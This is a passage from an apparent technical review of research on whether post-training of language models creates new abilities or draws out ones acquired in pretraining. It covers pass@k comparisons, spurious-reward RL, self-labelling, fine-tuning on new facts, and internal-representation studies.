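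The comparison also seems to cover more than post-training. The study treats the first stage of training as pretraining, but SmolLM3 was then trained on about 12.8 terabytes of further text before post-training. Some of the rise to 82.8 percent may have come from that intermediate stage. Post-training was also substantial, using about 150 gigabytes.

### The replies to the two critical studies

Raghavendra and colleagues argued that performance should level off quickly if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must specify a target score, because gaining the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. Their results support this, since Olmo3-32B made most of its gain with the first few thousand bits and very little with the next million.

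This reply rebuts the claim that a rising curve refutes the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. The researchers say there is no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score has to be for adaptation to count as superficial, and they decline to choose. Whether adaptation is superficial then becomes a matter of degree. The description is true of Olmo3-32B at 72 percent and doubtful for SmolLM3 at 58 percent. Raghavendra and colleagues' practical point also stands, since anyone who wants the higher score still has to supply the extra examples.

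Other researchers disagree with Chen and colleagues. They retrained only the output table in Olmo3-7B, which gave neither short programs nor good scores, and found that other methods did better with fewer bits. They also see no reason to define "superficial" as whatever a linear table can read from the top layer.

They are right that Chen and colleagues' method is a poor way to measure how much information adaptation needs, but it was designed to find where in the network the change has to happen. The new table couldn't recover the full gain in mathematics, so the post-trained model must compute something in its earlier layers that the base model doesn't compute on the same text, or at least doesn't make linearly readable at the top of the network. A change that takes few bits to specify can still alter every hidden state, as a good prompt does without changing the weights.

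### Why a bit count doesn't belong to the data alone

Counting 16 bits for every adapter weight probably overstates how much information an adapter holds. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored about 2 bits of random sequences per weight, though its true capacity may be higher. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained adapters, looking for the smallest file that kept 90 percent of the improvement.

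For mathematics, preserving the improvement took 0.41 bits per adapter weight on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The specialised model needed more bits even though it was already better at mathematics. This is hard to interpret because the improvement to be preserved differed between the two models, but it does show that the number of bits depends on the model as well as the data. A low count alone therefore doesn't measure how much the base model could already do.

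David and colleagues also separated the form of worked examples from their content. They paired each mathematics problem with the written solution to a different problem, kept the correct final answer, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. After they heavily compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9 percent, which is above the original model's accuracy and comparable with fine-tuning on the matching solutions.

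The model can't have learned how to solve the problems from solutions to other problems. The improvement of about five points probably came from the answer format and general style, which the compressed adapter kept while losing much of the harmful part. Most of the recovery came from weakening the adapter's effect. At least for this model and test, much of the apparent learning from good examples doesn't require good examples. On harder mathematics, the model fine-tuned on the proper solutions kept only 44 percent of the original model's accuracy, compared with 97 percent for the compressed adapter.

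### Facts that the model never had

Nothing so far shows that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues generally that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Facts are the easiest case to test, because researchers can check before fine-tuning whether a model can state them.

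Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how reliably a base version of Google's PaLM 2 could recall them. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting one greedy answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, "weakly known" if only random samples were right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

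They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers and tested it on other questions. The next table gives the results when all the training facts came from one category. The last column covers only test facts that the model knew reliably before fine-tuning.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test facts, after 50 passes |
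|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered every training question correctly, but it gave wrong answers to almost half of the test questions it used to answer reliably.

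Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple equation predicted accuracy quite well, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

When a training set has equal numbers of facts the model already knows and facts it doesn't, learning only the known facts gives an accuracy of about 40.6 percent, and learning the unknown ones as well lowers it to about 36.4 percent. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, so learning where a place is located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

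A plausible explanation is that the model learns to state answers it has no basis for. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the decline disappeared. The model then answered 56 to 59 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, however long it trained. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

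These results partly support the usual view. Fine-tuning on known facts mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had, and adding new facts was slow and harmful. But Gekhman and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning teaches only a format. All four training sets used the same simple format, yet training on "maybe known" facts gave the best results. Accuracy on other "maybe known" facts reached 69.9 percent, compared with 60.1 percent after training on highly known facts. The choice of examples therefore affected how well the model could use its existing knowledge. The study tested only one model because classifying each fact required so many answers.

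PaLM 2 answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly, no matter how the researchers fine-tuned it. The later *Inside-Out* study found that a probe could sometimes pick out a right answer that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts. If PaLM 2 had hidden knowledge of that kind, ordinary fine-tuning on other questions got the model to express hardly any of it.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can use a new fact after learning it. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the multi-step question was who the artist's father was. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, so it could answer those by memorisation alone. Accuracy on the multi-step questions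 rose from 12 to 37 percent, and from 27 to 55 percent in a copy that had first been trained on multi-step reasoning about older facts.

The test shows that fine-tuning can add facts that a model can use, which refutes the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining. It also shows that using a fact takes more than having it available. When the researchers put the event in the prompt, the original model answered only 34 percent of the multi-step questions, compared with 71 percent for the practised copy.

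### Training a model on its own labels

The opposite experiment is to fine-tune a model without giving it any answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training examples as true or false and then trained the models on those labels. Because the labels come from the model, they can't add outside knowledge.

Their method looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each set the score

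U = α × [sum of log p(label | its example, all other labelled examples)] − (number of contradictions)

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model already has. The second part penalises sets of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be true. Without that rule, the method might give every example the same label. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

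| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on benchmark or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging TruthfulQA answers | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, models trained on their own labels did almost as well as models trained on the correct labels. With ordinary prompts and no examples, they had often done no better than guessing. To check whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. Models trained on these labels did worse. The model's own mistakes seem to fit its representation of what is correct, which makes them easier to learn from.

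The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence yet on whether a base model can tell the truth from a popular falsehood. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9 percent without being told which answers were true, so its score can't be explained, as Chen and colleagues' output table can, by training labels that taught the model which answers the test counts as correct. However, TruthfulQA is public, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether its answers were in Llama's pretraining data. The model also only had to judge proposed answers, and a base model that can do this may still repeat the falsehood when it writes its own.

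The method uses only output probabilities, so the information was available there once the prompt contained enough consistent examples. That means it was not hidden knowledge in the strict sense. This case is closer to the logic checks on which a few worked examples moved a small model's threshold, except that here the model also worked out the examples' labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the success of such methods in terms of description length. A set of labels is coherent if it has a short description under the pretrained model. A program that trains the model on labels it produced itself therefore doesn't have to include those labels, only the questions, the search procedure and the consistency rule. In contrast, 2,560 independent true-or-false labels from outside could take up to 2,560 bits.

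The method finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, and the method did no better than guessing. Coherence could not reveal a preference that only the experimenters held. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to contrast-consistent search, that it may find some prominent feature other than the truth, could apply here too, although on these benchmarks the prominent feature happened to be the intended one.

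In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. When scored by a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, this assistant did about as well on average as one trained from human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. For judging tone and harmlessness, the human labels apparently added little that the base model couldn't supply. They added something in mathematics and coding, perhaps because people had labelled those examples more carefully.

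## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes it reliable

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can produce large gains in mathematics and programming. Because the model trains on its own attempts, the gains might come entirely from solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the base model many more attempts.

### Giving the base model more attempts

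The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, and drawing only k samples gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of samples, n, count the right ones, c, and calculate

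pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n samples, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With one right answer among 10 samples, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@100 is about 87 percent. Reinforcement learning then turns it into a model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60 percent however many attempts it gets. The base model's score passes the trained model's at 46 attempts.

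A crossing like this shows that, with enough samples, the base model produces right answers to more of the problems than the tuned model does. The tuned model may still have learned to solve a few new problems while losing a larger number of old ones. The crossing also doesn't make the base model as useful as the tuned one, because a user would still have to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

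Some right answers are also lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would get 64 percent of the problems right at least once if it had 1,024 attempts at each, and more than 99.9 percent if it had 8,192. Language models don't guess evenly, but a high score with that many attempts is weak evidence of reasoning ability unless someone reads the reasoning.

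### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts.

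They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

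Nearly all the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model mostly got better at the training problems, and its pass@256 on new ones fell by more than 4 points. Five other training algorithms gave pass@256 values between 67.0 and 69.7 percent, three of them slightly above the base model. The narrowing therefore seems to come more from training too long than from reinforcement learning itself.

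Part of the early gain probably comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues note that the base models, which had no worked examples in their prompts, often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the tuned model to four of six.

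Even this kind of check is difficult. One base-model solution printed as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model set up the right equation, but it added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then added 437 and 2 × 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it reached the right answer, 73. The model evidently had the method, but it got this answer partly by luck.

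Lucky guesses are less of a problem in coding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. The coding results showed the same pattern, although those comparisons started from models that had already been through some post-training. In one stretch of about 50 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, one of which the starting model had missed.

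By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that such training can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones easier to sample. Venhoff and colleagues drew a similar distinction after steering base models.

### Counting gains and losses separately

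Longer training might produce abilities that short runs do not. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 recipe, is meant to keep a model exploring during a long run. It penalises movement away from a reference copy of the model and periodically resets that copy.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so the comparison tests what reinforcement learning adds, not what pretraining supplied. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second ProRL version both solved 2,388, only the ProRL model solved 48, only the starting model solved 175, and neither solved 793.

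Chance should produce some gains and losses between two runs of the same model, but it is much less likely to produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

Reinforcement learning can still make a model much more reliable on problems it could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first version was right 96 percent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 percent before the training. With 2,048 attempts, both models reached 100 percent.

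ProRL did better where the tasks were less familiar. On three kinds of puzzle, it was still ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts, and 39 of the second version's 48 new successes were outside mathematics. This fits its supporters' argument that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning in areas that earlier training covered poorly. The AIME results are less useful because guessing numbers at random would do better than either model in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93.3 percent of the 2024 problems and ProRL solved 83.3 percent.

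Wu and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, using either fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8 percent to 36.0 percent), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 percent to 55.2 percent). Training this model on these problems therefore does not inevitably cause the loss of breadth.

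### Why a falling score can hide new ability

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training can hardly raise pass@256, whatever the model learns. Such training usually gives a model eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100 percent. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems.

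Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B support this. On two hard benchmarks, continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on the harder tests.

They also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that solves a problem 0.5 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts.

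Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose a method that gives most weight to the unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME problems from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30, but roughly matched the base model on three larger benchmarks. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the method has no right answer to reinforce and can only make the wrong ones less probable. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied attempts rather than a new skill.

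The results show that pass@256 can fall even when a model has gained new ability. The evidence that this training produced much new ability is weaker.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the right answer

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can already do, it may work even when the reward carries little information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct reward with worse ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning.

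| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 sampled answers | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Attempts picked at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. For this model and test, most of the gain from correct rewards was evidently possible without that information.

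Part of the explanation is that, after training, the model more often reasoned by writing Python code, without running it. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in about 90 percent or more afterward. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. If the model had used code in every answer, and the accuracy of answers with code had stayed the same, its score would have risen by 11.5 points. That is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

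According to a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, the training algorithm can amplify behaviour the model already favours, even when the reward is random, because it limits how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent of the current probability, a token at 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, the model could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards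 regardless of model family. According to the review, the question is still open.

Shao and colleagues also found that Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The results are strong evidence of elicitation in one family of models, Qwen, on familiar problems, and a good reason to distrust claims based only on that family.

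Prompts affect the results of training even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

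### Thirteen trained numbers

Another way to limit what reinforcement learning can teach is to let it change almost nothing. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed a layer's weights W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weights, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers can share. With 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. Fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120.

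Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information a model must absorb from each kind of training. A worked solution contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them all. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each, and three passes, so it provided at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

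A 26-byte update is too small to store the mathematics taught in a course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. But the 26 bytes don't include the original weights or the fixed matrices, which do most of the computation, so a small update can still add something important, as a short program can.

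The result is also weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. The model had already been through post-training, and its starting score depended on the test set-up. In a second experiment, the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before further training, and training 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8. The gain was larger on a group of six tests, most of them harder, where the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised that average to 55.2.

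Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. As with random rewards, the most striking evidence comes from the models most likely to have been trained on problems like those in the test.

### New combinations of old skills

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics benchmarks, where nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". They first taught a model the separate functions, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning.

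Reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability, if knowing how to combine two operations counts as an ability. The model learned to work out combinations it hadn't seen, including combinations of more functions than it had practised. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

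The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post that reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone made the model good at those functions but unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), which is sometimes on the opposite side of this debate, found much the same in mathematics. Models that often scored above 69 percent on two separate skills after training still struggled with problems that needed both, and they almost never found a new kind of solution.

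The results of *Select and Improve* (2026), in which models solved chains of algebra problems, are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning extended the chains that models could solve to between three and five parts if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without the two-part chains, it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. The model may need to combine skills at least occasionally before reinforcement learning has any success to reinforce, and this could happen more easily with strings than with algebra.

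*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also supports the view that reinforcement learning adds new ability. A small model first learned single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then received a reward only for reaching the right final string. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a matching set-up in which the pretraining examples were random sequences of legal steps rather than attempts to reach a goal, so the model had no examples of planning to imitate.

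### When the researchers control pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran perhaps the most informative test, because they controlled both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They generated word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo and set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model only on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of varying difficulty and measured pass@128. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

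On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found on familiar benchmarks. On longer problems, pass@128 also rose, by up to 42 percent, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a range the pretrained model could sometimes solve. Training on these problems also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model could hardly solve.

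The common algorithm GRPO needs occasional success because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and GRPO reinforces none of the attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving the model a little help from a teacher on a few problems near its limit. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the teacher may have supplied some of the new reasoning.

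In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting for the stories, which appeared only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then included harder problems in both settings. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 percent, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include some simple problems in the second setting, but not long ones.

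These gains can still be described as reliability. Suppose a problem takes 15 steps and a model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 2,000 attempts, and its pass@128 will be 6 percent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the problem in a fifth of its attempts, and its pass@128 will be nearly 100 percent. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. For long problems, becoming more reliable and becoming more able may therefore be the same change.

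These experiments show that reinforcement learning can add abilities of this kind, but they use small models or invented tasks, so they don't show how often it does so in commercial models. They also suggest that the benchmark studies came out differently because school and competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

### Whether post-training is still too small to teach much

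The 2022 argument about InstructGPT relied on the fact that post-training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. That share has since grown. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that AI companies "spend more compute on RL than on pre-training at this point", but he based this on what people say on Twitter and gave no figures. His remark is weak evidence for the exact share, though it fits Lambert's account of where developers' budgets are going.

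Even the controlled experiment used a substantial amount of reinforcement learning. By Zhang, Neubig and Yue's conversion formula, 200,000 training samples with six attempts each would take as much compute as pretraining on about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 10 billion tokens on which the model was actually pretrained.

A larger budget removes the old reason for thinking that models can't learn much from post-training, but it doesn't prove that they learn more. In the same interview, Sutskever said that long attempts use a lot of compute and each produce relatively little learning. Marking a 10,000-token attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit about correctness, while a new document of the same length could provide 20,000 bits, at an average of 2 bits per token.

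But a model can still become highly skilled when each attempt provides only a few bits. AlphaZero learned to play Go better than human experts from the results of games against itself. A right-or-wrong mark is a very inefficient way to teach someone's date of birth, but it can be enough to improve a strategy over many attempts. Yue and colleagues reply that language is a much larger space to search than Go, so a language model depends on pretraining to produce attempts worth rewarding. That is a good reason to expect new strategies to develop from old ones, as they did in the string and word-problem experiments, but it doesn't rule out new strategies.

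The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show what fully trained systems can do. They don't show whether that ability came from pretraining or post-training, because they came without a comparison to the base model. A fair comparison would give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts, and check its proofs in the same way.

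## Comparing one model's internals before and after post-training

Most of the comparisons so far concern what a base model and its tuned version can produce. Because post-training usually leaves the network's design unchanged, researchers can also run both versions on the same text and compare their hidden states. If post-training only made existing knowledge usable, the model should represent facts in much the same way before and after.

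### Where a model recalls a fact

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence inside base and post-trained models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, they used the base model, its official Instruct version, and a version other developers had fine-tuned on examples only.

To find where a model recalls a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

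1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the replacement moves the model's answer from FALSE toward TRUE.

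Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the information matters. The maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. These correlations are a little less impressive than they sound, because the maps were bound to agree in many places. Most positions have little effect in either model, and the researchers set the lower half of the scale to zero.

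Moving hidden states from one model to the other is more informative. Du and colleagues found that putting the base model's hidden states into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the post-trained model can still use the base model's representations but has also developed new ones. These new representations may encode facts the base model already had, but in a form that its later layers can't use.

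### Truth carries over better than refusal

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones:

t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

The resulting direction can serve as a probe. Adding it to a hidden state, or subtracting it, can also flip the model's answer between TRUE and FALSE. The same method gives a refusal direction when applied to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how well directions from the base model worked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

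| Test on the Instruct model | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in classifying statements, six sets | 82–99% | 81–99% |
| Share of the possible shift between TRUE and FALSE | 0.62–0.88 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | 100% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmful requests after removing the direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |

The truth direction carried over almost perfectly from the base model to the Instruct model. The researchers always tested it on a set of statements they hadn't used to find it. In Llama, the base model's probe averaged 93 percent accuracy on the Instruct model's hidden states, compared with 90 percent on the base model's own. In Mistral, it averaged 89 and 86 percent. Post-training may therefore have made truth a little easier to read along a direction that already existed, although much of Llama's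 improvement came from statements about cities.

These were simple statements, such as "The otter is a mammal", so we can learn little from the results about popular misconceptions. Du and colleagues also didn't compare the probes with output probabilities. We therefore still don't know whether the factual gap that Gekhman and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models existed before post-training.

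The base Llama's refusal direction mostly failed to carry over to the post-trained models. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so post-training clearly changed this behaviour. However, adding the base direction to the version fine-tuned only on examples made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. That version's own direction worked in the Instruct model 98 percent of the time, although different developers had trained the two. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a post-trained model's refusal direction made a base model refuse. Apparently, the base model can already produce refusals, and post-training changes what triggers them.

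To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make a model's output probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights rather than their activity, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

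### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with versions fine-tuned on examples, using Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, centered kernel alignment, compares the relative positions that two models give the same inputs. A score of 1 means the arrangements match, apart from rotation and overall scale.

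In the 32-billion-parameter model, similarity stayed above 0.98 through about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state also moved much further in the last five layers than in earlier ones. Larger numbers in the last layers may account for some of that jump, but the similarity score, which isn't affected by scale, shows the same pattern.

This seems to support the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes the output. However, the layers that change most may not be the most useful to train. Zhao and colleagues added small trainable adapters to different fifths of the network and fine-tuned them for school mathematics. With OLMo 2 7B, training one block of intermediate layers gave 37.5 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent when they spread about the same number of trainable weights over all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last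 fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output table could recover only part of the gain in mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. In the example they report, the swap changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. These effects are too small to show which layers are responsible for following instructions.

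### Features that appear only in the chat model

A crosscoder compares two models in more detail. It is a small network that learns one shared dictionary of features, such as "the user is asking for a summary", from both models' hidden states. Each feature has the same strength in both models for a given piece of text, but a separate direction in each:

- base hidden state ≈ sum of (feature strength × base direction)
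- chat hidden state ≈ sum of (feature strength × chat direction)

If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this can be badly misleading. The original training method penalises the length of each direction, so it can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the method classified 3,176 features as chat-only. The researchers then checked how well each one also explained the base model's hidden states, and found that most were not specific to the chat model.

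A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features active, largely fixed the problem. The remaining chat-only features included several kinds of refusal, questions about the model's own experiences, and false statements by the user. The last of these is consistent with the shared truth direction, because a base model could represent that a statement is false without having a feature for a user's mistake that an assistant should correct.

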